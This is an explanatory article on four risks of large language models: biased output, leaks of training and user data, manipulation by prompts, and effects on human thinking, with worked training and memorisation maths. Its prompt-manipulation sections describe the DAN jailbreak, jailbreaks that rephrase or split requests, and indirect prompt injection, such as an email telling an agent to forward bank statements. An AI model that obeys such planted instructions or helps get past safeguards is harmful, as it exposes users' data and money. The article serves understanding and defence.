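# Four risks of large language models: biased output, disclosed data, manipulated prompts and effects on human thinking

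## Language models, ChatGPT and the four risks

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to act as an assistant. LLMs write and summarise text, translate, answer questions and produce computer code. ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, brought them to the general public. Since then experts have repeatedly named four risks: the models reflect and may amplify bias in their training data, they can disclose sensitive information, attackers can manipulate them with malicious prompts, and relying on them may weaken human thinking over time.

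### How developers build a language model

Software first converts the text to numbers by splitting it into tokens, usually words or parts of words, and looking up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. One common method builds this vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair, so that a common word becomes one token and a rare word several. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and estimates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. After "The nurse said that", a model might give "she" a probability of 0.5 and "he" 0.1, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens.

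A language model is made up of layers of connected nodes, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report*. The strength of each connection is a number, called a "weight" or parameter, and training means adjusting these numbers. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism determines which parts of the input matter most for each prediction.

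In pretraining, the first stage of training, the software takes a stretch of real text, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows, and computes a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. The software then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and moves on to more text. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true, fair or private. The model is therefore trained to predict slurs and phone numbers in the same way as theorems, which leads to worries about bias and memorised text.

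The training text comes from across the internet. Developers filter it to reduce harmful content and remove duplicates, and some of this work takes a lot of human labour. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The result, a "base model", is good at continuing text but not at helping users. Given a question, it may well continue with five more, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For ChatGPT, human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and used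 its scores to train the chatbot to produce replies that people would rank highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it makes the trainers' preferences a possible source of bias in addition to the web text.

Developers can directly reward correct answers in mathematics and code, where software can check them. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computing when a model is used. Test results from 2023 may not apply to the models of 2026, one reason being that the newer models have had much training of a kind the earlier ones lacked.

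### From model to chatbot to agent

People use systems that contain one or more models. For instance, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Such a system may also include a filter that blocks harmful input or output. A researcher who tests a model on its own is therefore testing something slightly different from the product.

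At each turn, the system gives the model its context, which is all the text available to the model when it answers. For example, a furniture shop might build a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. The shop's developer writes instructions telling the model to be polite, discuss only the shop's products and keep the staff discount code secret. When a customer asks about a late sofa, the software looks up the order and adds the delivery record to the context. The model receives the instructions, question and record as one sequence of tokens, with special markers between the parts.

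The model then produces its reply by repeating the step it practised in pretraining. It computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text, until the reply is complete. The pick usually involves chance, so the same prompt can yield different replies, and a careful test has to run each prompt many times. Developers train models to give the shop's instructions priority over the customer's, and both priority over anything in a retrieved document, but the model receives all of this text as a single sequence of tokens.

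A conversation does not change the model's weights. When ChatGPT appears to remember a user from last month, the service has saved notes or old conversations and added them to the context again.

A chatbot becomes an agent when developers connect the model to tools such as email, a browser or a code editor, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. The model writes a request in a set format, for example to search an inbox for the word "invoice". The surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model then writes either its next request or its final reply. As a result, emails and web pages written by strangers enter the context during a task.

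ChatGPT moved in this direction in stages. It gained web browsing through plugins in 2023 and an agent that worked on its own computer in July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested asking the agent to plan a Japanese breakfast and buy the ingredients. The current version, Dots, dates from September 2026. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* proposes a task that illustrates how much such an agent must be able to access. The agent finds that a television the user bought some weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

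### The release of ChatGPT and its spread

OpenAI presented GPT-2 in 2019 and began offering GPT-3 to developers in 2020. Researchers had already found stereotypes and memorised text in models of that generation when ChatGPT made a later model available to anyone through a free web page in 2022.

One million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days, and after a year it had 100 million weekly users, according to the Korean news report *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026). Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, put the number at 500 million at the end of March 2025 and about 700 million that August, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). Growth then slowed for a while. CTV News reported 900 million in late February 2026 and, on 31 July, more than one billion active users across all of OpenAI's products. A month later, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*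 (2026) reported more than one billion weekly users for ChatGPT, and at the end of September its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a figure of 1.2 billion.

These are the company's own counts, and some cover only ChatGPT while others cover all its products, so they are a better guide to the order of magnitude than to monthly growth. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five that Google handles, reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026), also calls for caution because the company did not explain how it compared the two. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use the chatbot more often, and for a broader range of tasks, over time.

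Mass use made the concerns academics had already raised more pressing. With 1.2 billion weekly users, a fault that affected one in 100,000 would reach 12,000 people every week. A slant in one model can also appear in a very large number of conversations, whereas a biased newspaper or teacher reaches only its own readers or class.

People also type personal details into ChatGPT. OpenAI's page on advertising describes users who are looking for a job or planning a renovation and who explain their priorities and constraints. Few people had confided such things to a research model. Anyone with a browser could now use prompts to try to bypass the system's rules, and pupils and office workers could use it for writing they had previously done themselves.

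### The four risks

Bias means a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats groups of people or points of view. Suppose a manager repeatedly asks a model for reference letters for a man and a woman with identical records, and the woman's letters praise warmth while the man's praise leadership. The model may only be reflecting a pattern in its training data. Bias amplification means that the difference in the output is larger than the one in the training data or in a stated benchmark, such as labour statistics. If women hold 40% of the posts in an occupation but only 10% of those in the model's stories, the model has amplified the gap relative to that benchmark. Measuring a difference is not enough to determine whether it is unfair.

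Disclosure of sensitive information means that private or confidential data reaches someone who should not have it, through the model or the service around it. For example, an employee who pastes a colleague's medical note into a chatbot to shorten it has passed the note to an outside company, even if nobody there reads it.

Malicious prompts can manipulate a model through jailbreaks or prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to ignore its own safety rules. In an early example from 2023, users asked ChatGPT to play a character named DAN, for "Do Anything Now", who would answer questions that ChatGPT refused. In prompt injection, text in the model's input makes it act against the instructions of its developer or user. The injection is indirect when the text is in a document, email or web page, and the user is then usually the victim. For example, a user could ask an agent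 to summarise the morning's emails, one of which tells the agent to forward the user's bank statements. Writing about browser agents, OpenAI called the problem an open challenge. It said that such text can appear in places including calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and social media posts, and that the possible results include sending money and deleting files.

The fourth risk concerns the user's own thinking. It covers three distinct things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Cognitive offloading is using an outside aid, such as a shopping list, for mental work one would otherwise do unaided, and it is often sensible. Deskilling is the loss of a skill after relying on an aid. It shows only when the aid is gone, as when a student who has drafted every essay with a chatbot has to write one by hand in an exam. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without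 enough checking, even when there are signs that it is wrong. A traveller who books a trip based on a chatbot's visa advice, although the embassy's page contradicts it, shows automation bias without having lost any skill.

### Three routes by which data gets out

"The chatbot leaked my data" can describe three quite different events, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

A language model can disclose text from its training data. Memorisation is the storage of specific training text in a model's parameters in a form the model can reproduce, and extraction is getting the model to output that text. This can affect people who have never used a chatbot, for example if the training data included an old web page with their address. Taking the page down after training does not remove the address from the model, because the trained weights stay the same.

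The company that runs the service also holds users' conversations, uploaded files, saved "memories", and account and payment details. A software fault, a break-in or a careless employee can expose this data even if the model never outputs it. In March 2023, for example, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The company may also use the data in ways that users did not expect. ChatGPT's advertising system chooses ads based on the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, the user's wider ChatGPT history. OpenAI states that advertisers get no access to private conversations. If a company trains later models on conversations, those models may memorise text from them. ChatGPT users can opt out of this training.

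An agent with the right permissions can read an inbox or a shared drive and send part of it elsewhere, even if the contents were never in the training data or an earlier chat. In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, the campaign group Privacy International asked what permissions an agent needs to look at a person's calendar and email, and what else it processes when it does so. The group also quoted OpenAI's acknowledgement that there are new risks because the agent "can work directly with your data". OpenAI requires the user's confirmation before consequential actions. Prompt injection matters most for this kind of disclosure, because the attacker is instructing an agent that already has access to the user's data.

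### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on these risks. Expert judgement records which harms informed people expected, and when. Theory explains why a harm should follow from the way a model works, and sometimes shows what no defence can guarantee. In controlled tests, researchers send a model prompts they have designed and measure its responses. These tests show how that model behaves under those conditions, but not how often ordinary users encounter the same behaviour. Randomised experiments on people can show that the model caused a change in learning or opinion, though usually over hours or weeks. Surveys can cover longer habits and many more people, but it is hard to tell cause from effect in their results, since people who already find writing hard may be the first to use a chatbot. Records from systems in use can show that a harm has happened outside the laboratory, but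 they omit harms that nobody noticed or chose to report.

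## What experts warned of, and what later expert reviews concluded

### Warnings before ChatGPT

The best-known warning from the years before ChatGPT came from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that joins up word sequences from its training text according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". Bender called the paper the first exhaustive review of the literature on the risks of fast-growing language models, according to the University of Washington's news service, UW News. She and her colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so the reliability of each warning depends on the studies behind it.

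Experts warned that bias can enter a dataset through who writes the text and how developers collect and filter it. Internet users are younger than the world's population and more often live in developed countries. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Women and girls made up 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors. People who feel unwelcome on large sites may set up their own, but software that collects web pages by following links is less likely to find a small blog. The developers of one large dataset then filtered out every page with any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, which removes pornography but also pages that gay and transgender people write for each other.

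Bender and colleagues concluded that racist and sexist views are more common in the English training text than in public opinion. If so, even a model that reproduced its data accurately would overrepresent them. Figures support several steps in their argument, but not this conclusion, because nobody had measured what share of the text expressed such views. The claim that models pick up bias had stronger evidence. For instance, other researchers had found that the language model BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Bender and colleagues also predicted that the problem would reinforce itself as people published biased output and developers trained later models on it.

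The paper supported its privacy warning with an experiment in which researchers had extracted personal details from a language model and found larger models more vulnerable than smaller ones. On trust, it argued that people read meaning and intent into any fluent text, and gave the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The case shows the harm that can come from accepting a machine's output unchecked, though the machine was a translation system and not a chatbot. The paper did not discuss users who lose a skill over time or attackers who plant instructions in a model's input.

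Later that year, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) listed 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, grouped into six areas: discrimination, information hazards such as privacy leaks, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from human-like chatbots, and environmental and economic harms. They all worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which was building such models itself. They drew on research from several fields, reports by campaign groups and journalists, and their own experience. They did not cover benefits or risks that seemed to depend on capabilities several years away.

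The most useful thing about their list, as evidence, is that they marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". In the later version, Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, explained that an observed risk had already shown up in language models, while an anticipated one had not but seemed likely enough to deserve attention. The abstract still counts 21 risks, but the text has 20 headings, ten of each kind. Set against the four risks, the labels look like this:

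| Harm | Label in 2022 | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | Observed | GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases |
| Leaks of private training text | Observed | GPT-2 produced phone numbers and email addresses; a coding tool based on GPT-3 produced working access keys |
| Correct guesses about a person's private traits | Anticipated | Other software was already predicting age and political leaning from tweets |
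| Users confiding more in a human-like chatbot | Anticipated | People told a human-like chatbot more than a machine-like one in one study |
| Over-reliance on a human-like chatbot | Anticipated | Google researchers noted that people who mistake an AI for a human sometimes rely on it too much |
| Instructions hidden in the model's input | None | None |
| Loss of skill over time | None | None |

The taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues has no entry for hidden instructions. Its "malicious uses" category covers people who use a model to harm others, for example by mass-producing disinformation, but not outsiders who turn a model against its own user. Such attackers had little to gain at the time, because most models answered whoever typed the prompt and had no access to anyone's inbox. Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, a few months after the taxonomy appeared.

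### Warnings about ChatGPT

On 4 December 2022, four days after ChatGPT's release, the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi of the University of California, Berkeley posted examples of its output on Twitter. When he asked for a computer function that would decide from a person's race and gender whether they would be a good scientist, ChatGPT wrote one that returned "true" only for white men. The outputs were real, but Piantadosi had selected them, and he had asked for a judgement by race and gender. The examples show that OpenAI's filters could fail, but not how often ChatGPT would have refused the same request or whether a user with an ordinary question would have seen anything similar.

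Others linked the risk of bias to the way companies make these systems. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, told *Nature* in February 2023 that chatbots might embed assumptions such as the superiority of particular cultures. She doubted that companies from those cultures would try hard to remove them. *Should ChatGPT be biased?*, written that year by Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, lists human labelling, product design and company policy among the sources of bias, along with the training text and the algorithms. If he is right, cleaner training text alone will not remove the bias. Neither measured how biased ChatGPT was.

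Security researchers had more evidence for their warnings. In April 2023 Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich told *MIT Technology Review* that he expected "pretty much a disaster" for security and privacy as companies built chatbots into their products. He had measured memorisation himself when he helped run the experiment that extracted personal details from GPT-2. Assistants that read a user's email were only just coming onto the market, so he had to extrapolate their risks from demonstrations.

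That August the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for ranking software flaws, published its first list of the ten most serious vulnerabilities in applications built on language models. Prompt injection came first, disclosure of sensitive information sixth and over-reliance ninth. In the November 2024 edition, prompt injection was still first and disclosure had risen to second. Hundreds of specialists compiled the first list by proposing vulnerabilities and voting on them, so its order reflects what practitioners worried about, not how many attacks had occurred.

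The warning about human thinking came last and had the least evidence. In 2024 Ismail Dergaa and colleagues proposed the term "AI-chatbot-induced cognitive atrophy" in *Frontiers in Psychology*. Citing the principle of "use it or lose it", they argued that mental abilities need exercise and that people who hand reasoning and recall to a chatbot exercise them less. They tested no chatbot users themselves but called for such research. "Atrophy" is a strong word for this hypothesis, because in medicine it means that tissue has wasted away, and nobody had shown that in people who use chatbots.

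### Those who disagreed

Few critics denied that ChatGPT could write something racist or that a clever user could trick it. People disagreed about how much such faults mattered and whether the general alarm rested on an exaggerated idea of the technology.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that the letter focused on speculative dangers and overstated what the models could do. But they supported two of the four warnings, counting people's reliance on inaccurate tools and the security holes in assistants that handle personal data among the real dangers. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors also objected to the letter, and wanted regulators to deal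 with what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data.

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed such fears as "preposterously ridiculous". He thought human-level AI was still far off and that engineers could choose not to build it if it proved unsafe.

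The two sides disagreed mainly about which risks lawmakers should prioritize. People who put present harms first thought that lawmakers have limited attention, and that talk of all-powerful machines flatters the companies that make them. Those who had signed the statement thought that waiting for proof of a catastrophe would mean acting too late. Neither side gave a reason to doubt the evidence that models are biased or leak training text.

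The worry about human thinking met a more direct objection from Altman, who said in January 2023 that schools had adapted to calculators by changing what they tested and that he expected them to adapt to generated text too. The comparison has some merit, because most people lose little by leaving long division to a machine. But a calculator does one narrow step of a problem, whereas a chatbot can do a whole essay, including deciding what to argue. Altman's expectation was also based on no more data about chatbot users than the warnings of atrophy were.

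### The international reviews of 2026

Two large groups of experts have since reviewed the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which covers research published before December 2025. The scientific panel of the United Nations (2026), which has 40 members from all regions of the world, released a preliminary report on 1 July and plans a comprehensive one for 2027.

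The two reviews differ in scope. Bengio and colleagues limited this edition of the Safety Report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. That excluded bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered, and they referred readers to the UN panel, among others, for such broader concerns. People argued over a similar division in 2023. Because the Safety Report's scope was limited in this way, its omission of bias is not evidence that the problem has gone away.

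On bias, the United Nations panel finds growing evidence that badly designed or badly tested AI systems can contribute to discrimination. This evidence covers AI in general, not only chatbots. The panel's most concrete material on language models concerns the languages they handle. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise models for only a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has mistranslated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". Weidinger and colleagues listed worse performance for some languages as an observed risk in 2022, and according to the panel, recent studies show that the gap is not narrowing. The panel gives no overall figure for how biased current models are. Such a figure would be hard to produce because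 companies change their models often and bias has no single measure.

The panel's privacy findings differ in emphasis from the early warnings. The panel is most concerned about governments and companies collecting and reusing personal data on a vast scale, governments for surveillance and companies for AI. It also points to companion chatbots, which gather intimate details from lonely users. Weidinger and colleagues had described a similar risk, that people would confide in human-like systems, and labelled it "anticipated". The panel mentions memorisation only briefly, although it was the risk for which experts had the best evidence in 2021. The panel thinks it remains difficult to verify whether a system memorises and leaks sensitive data, and it reaches no conclusion about how much today's models leak.

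Both groups consider manipulation by prompts, but they discuss different attacks. Bengio and colleagues find that it has become harder to get harmful output from a model, although users still sometimes succeed with jailbreaks, by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. They recommend several layers of safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. The United Nations panel adds that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training text than in English, so a safeguard that works in English may fail in other languages.

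Prompt injection had no heading in the 2022 taxonomy, but its success rate has since been measured. The panel reports that attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documentation or code that the agents read. That figure is the highest result, not the average, and it applies to coding agents rather than to chatbots in general. The panel argues that evaluators should test the whole system in use, including its tools and users, not just the model.

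Both expert groups are cautious about the effects on human thinking, and their conclusions agree fairly closely. Bengio and colleagues write of "early evidence" that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, citing sources that include a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. The UN panel concludes that AI can undermine critical thinking when it replaces mental effort instead of supporting it, which leaves open the possibility that some tools help people learn. It cites a school trial in Turkey in which the chatbot's design made a large difference. The panel considers it an open question whether AI will deskill work. Neither group adopts the idea of atrophy. Over-reliance was an "anticipated" risk in 2022, and four years later there was some evidence for it.

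### How much weight expert judgement can bear

Experts are good at noticing how something could go wrong before anyone can count the cases. Evidence has since emerged for several harms that they only anticipated in 2021 and 2022. However, agreement among experts is weaker support than it looks, because the same sources and people appear repeatedly.

Weidinger and colleagues cited Bender and colleagues among the papers they built on, and their 2022 version borrowed that paper's example of people who say "women doctors" as though a doctor were normally a man. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere published the AI Risk Repository, a database that began with 777 risks from 43 earlier lists. They adapted its main categories from the 2022 taxonomy. The database is a good guide to what experts have written about, but a risk that appears in many lists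 may be based on only a few experiments.

The people overlap as well. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the report and members of the panel. Atoosa Kasirzadeh worked on the DeepMind taxonomy and later joined the Safety Report's writing group. Some overlap is likely because few people know the subject well, and it doesn't make the conclusions wrong. But when both reviews warn of weaker critical thinking, the number of studies behind the warning is better evidence than the number of institutions repeating it.

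Selection affects who gets heard. Journalists look for a quotable warning, security researchers build careers on finding flaws, and AI companies employ many of the people who know their models best. The 2026 reviews partly correct for this. Kapoor, who with Narayanan accused the pause letter of exaggeration, is in the Safety Report's writing group, and Narayanan is a senior adviser. But Bender and Gebru are not among its writers or senior advisers, nor are they on the UN panel. The panel warns that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings, and choosing different panel members cannot make up for missing studies.

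Experts made few forecasts that could turn out false, and this is the hardest weakness to repair. Weidinger and colleagues expected more of the anticipated risks to be observed over time, but they gave no date or rate, and a single documented case would be enough to reclassify a risk as observed. Bender and colleagues made a bolder claim that even large companies probably could not afford to retrain their models fully often enough to keep up with changes in language and social attitudes. This worry now looks overstated because companies have since released a series of new models and connected them to the web, though newer text can still leave out the same people. The warning about thinking would have been much easier to judge if someone had predicted in 2023 how far the unaided exam marks of pupils who used a chatbot all year would fall behind those of pupils who did not.

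## How training data shapes output: the theory of bias and memorisation

Two of the experts' warnings, biased output and leaks of training text, follow from the way a language model learns. Pretraining penalises the model by −ln of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Suppose that after a phrase about a nurse, "she" follows in 70% of the training cases and "he" in 30%. If the model gives "she" a probability of q, its average penalty is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is 0.69 for q = 0.5, 0.61 for q = 0.7 and 0.76 for q = 0.9, with the minimum at exactly q = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies in its data, whatever they are.

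The same rule leads the model to copy training text. A common phrase has many continuations in that text, so the best prediction spreads probability among them, but the first half of a letter that someone once posted online has only one. The penalty is then lowest if the model gives every token of the second half a probability of 1.

No model has enough capacity to reach the lowest penalty on every text. Google's small model VaultGemma, for example, has one billion parameters, and its developers drew on 13 trillion tokens of text, according to the technical report *VaultGemma* (2025). A model therefore mostly learns regularities that help with many texts, and stores a particular passage only where this lowers the total penalty enough. Theory explains why some passages end up in the weights, but researchers have to test a model to find out which ones and how many.

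### How bias gets into the data and the model

Pretraining weights text by the token rather than by the person, so people who write more have more influence. Suppose one group of writers supplies 80% of the sentences about nurses and uses "she" in 75% of them, while everyone else uses "she" in 50%. The overall share is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%. If each group supplied half the sentences, it would be 62.5%. The uneven authorship that Bender and colleagues described is enough to shift the result, even when nobody writes anything hostile or false.

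Developers then decide how much weight to give each source. VaultGemma's developers weighted sources by quality and used some documents up to seven times, though they used documents from most sources fewer than three times. This makes sense if the aim is a capable model, but any judgement of what counts as good text also gives more influence to the people who write that way.

Filters change the mixture again. Google filtered VaultGemma's data to reduce unsafe content and remove certain personal information. Suppose a filter based on a list of forbidden words happens to remove half of the smaller group's sentences about nurses and none of the larger group's. Of every 100 original sentences, 90 remain, 65 of them with "she", so the share with "she" rises from 70% to 72%. This can happen even if no word on the list is about nurses or gender.

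Post-training adds the preferences of the people who rate answers. In the standard method, if 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model learns to score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The language model is then trained to get high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving too far from the starting model. If the starting model gave A and B equally often, the optimal ratio of A to B is (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With β = 1, A makes up 60% of the answers, the same as among the raters. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 58 to 1, and A makes up 98%. A small β can thus turn a modest majority among raters into almost all of the answers that users see. The same effect can reduce a bias, for instance if most raters prefer answers that don't assume a nurse is a woman.

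### Bias amplification and the choice of words

The usual measure of bias amplification comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, who studied software that labels photographs. They counted how often an activity o, such as cooking, occurs with a group g, such as women, and divided by the count for all groups:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′), summed over all groups g′

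Let b* be this score in the training data and b̃ the score in the model's output. With two groups, an activity leans towards g if b* is above ½, and the model has amplified that bias if b̃ is larger than b*. Women did 66% of the cooking in the training photographs and 84% in the software's labels, an amplification of 0.18. The mean amplification is the sum of b̃ − b* over all pairs in which the activity leans towards the group, divided by the number of activities.

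Mean amplification across the 212 activities was 0.05, and only 46% of them showed amplification. It was stronger where the training data was already lopsided, averaging 0.072 for activities with a score above 0.7. Individual activities can change far more than the mean. For "serving", men's share fell from 40% to 12%.

For language models, one source of amplification is the last step, in which software picks a token from the model's probabilities. The model first gives each token v a score ℓ(v). Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, set out the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities:

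P(v) = exp(ℓ(v)/T) / Σ exp(ℓ(u)/T), summed over all tokens u

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. At T = 1, the software samples from the model's learned probabilities. Changing the temperature has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, this means squaring the probabilities, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09 before rescaling. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the software always chooses the most likely token.

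| How the software picks the word | Share of "she" | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful sampling, T = 1 | 70% | 0 |
| Sampling at T = 0.5 | 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), about 84% | 0.14 |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 0.30 |

The model and its training data are the same in all three rows. Another common setting, top-k sampling, keeps only the k most likely tokens. If "she" has a probability of 70%, "he" 25% and "they" 5%, then with k = 2 the model can no longer choose "they", and the probability of "she" rises to 74%.

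Developers have good reason to favour likely tokens, because this makes the output more accurate. If the nurse's pronoun is "she" 70% of the time, always guessing "she" is right 70% of the time, but sampling in proportion is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, make the same point with photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses. If the training data has twice as many nurses as doctors, the most accurate software labels all of these women nurses.

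The table assumes that the model is equally uncertain after every prompt, but real prompts contain clues. After "the nurse straightened his tie", even greedy decoding would probably produce "he". How much a chatbot amplifies a bias therefore depends on its users' prompts, its settings and its post-training, and the formula alone can't give a figure for any product. Outsiders also rarely have the training counts that the measure of Zhao and colleagues requires, so they have to use another benchmark, which can reverse the result. If women held 88% of nursing posts, a model that wrote "she" 84% of the time could amplify the bias in its training data and still understate the share of women in the job.

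### When models train on model output

Bender and colleagues expected biased output to end up in the training data of later models. This can greatly amplify the bias. If each new model trains only on text that the previous one wrote at a temperature of 0.5, the share of "she" rises from 70% in the human text to 84% in the first model's output, 97% in the second's and 99.9% in the third's.

Fresh human text limits this. Taori and Hashimoto analysed a web that gains m human-made and k model-made examples in each round, with a new model trained on everything so far. They proved that if a model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ, its distance from the original human bias stays below δ(m + k)/m, however many rounds follow. In the nurse example, δ is about 0.15 at a temperature of 0.5. If people write half of the new text, the limit is 0.30. Calculated round by round,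 the output levels off at about 96% "she", which is 0.26 above the human text. If people wrote only a tenth of the new text, the limit would be 1.5, which would not constrain the result because a share cannot exceed 1.

In experiments with language models, toxic and repetitive text increased over the rounds. Sampling was much more stable than beam search, which looks for the most likely sequence of several tokens. The proof assumes that the prompts and the bias in human writing stay the same over time, so it doesn't cover the possibility that people who read a lot of chatbot text may start to write like it.

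A model trained on another model's output can lose rare material even if that output is sampled faithfully. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Early on, a model loses the "tails" of the data, meaning rare words, facts and styles, and later its output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data. The main cause is chance. If a dialect word makes up one in 1,000 words and the next model trains on a sample of 1,000 words, the probability that the sample lacks the word is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the word is missing and the model sees no other data, it cannot recover the word.

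They tested this by repeatedly fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on text that the previous version had written. When they discarded all the original text, performance fell noticeably, and by the fifth generation the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When they kept a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. The model wrote its text by beam search, which favours likely sequences, so the experiment combined the loss of rare items with the kind of amplification that Taori and Hashimoto had found. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what happens when people sample text from a much larger chatbot and post some of it online.

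Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) made the strongest objection in *Position*. They pointed out that the alarming results mostly come from experiments that discard all earlier data after each generation, whereas the web's existing text remains available after a model is trained. If model-made text accumulates alongside human text, the average error does not grow without limit, even when human text becomes a tiny fraction of the total. They also calculated that in Shumailov and colleagues' simplest mathematical model, with as much text as the web holds, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

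Part of the dispute over model collapse is about its definition. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another disagreed because it had stopped rising. Researchers remain divided, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still holds that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

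Average error is not the most important quantity for bias, because a model can improve on average while getting worse at a minority dialect that contributes little to the average. Schaeffer and colleagues expect that some rare material will be lost, at an unknown rate, and that the harm will often fall on smaller groups. They also note that nobody had shown whether accumulating data protects rare material as it protects the average. The fear that future models will become useless therefore has little support, but the loss of rare material remains an open concern.

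### Memorised and extractable text

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines extractable text in a way that is easy to test. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains a passage of k tokens followed directly by s, and the model outputs exactly s when it is given that passage and always picks the most likely token. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model outputs "555-6789" when given "My phone number is", the number is extractable with four words of context.

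A model can reproduce training text exactly without having memorised it, because some text is predictable. Any good model can continue "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, therefore require a comparison with similar text that cannot have been in the model's training data. In their test on Wikipedia articles, chance matches could account for about a quarter of the apparent successes when the model had to produce ten tokens, but very few when it had to produce 50. They also point out that a model may have memorised a passage even if no practical prompt brings it out.

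Repetition makes extraction easier because a passage that occurs 100 times adds its penalty to the total 100 times, so storing it lowers the total 100 times as much as storing a passage that occurs once. Larger models can store more particular passages. A longer prompt helps because it narrows down the source. If 1,000 different numbers follow "My phone number is" in the training data, a model that matches the frequencies gives each of them a probability of one in 1,000. If the prompt also includes the owner's name and the preceding sentences, only one number fits.

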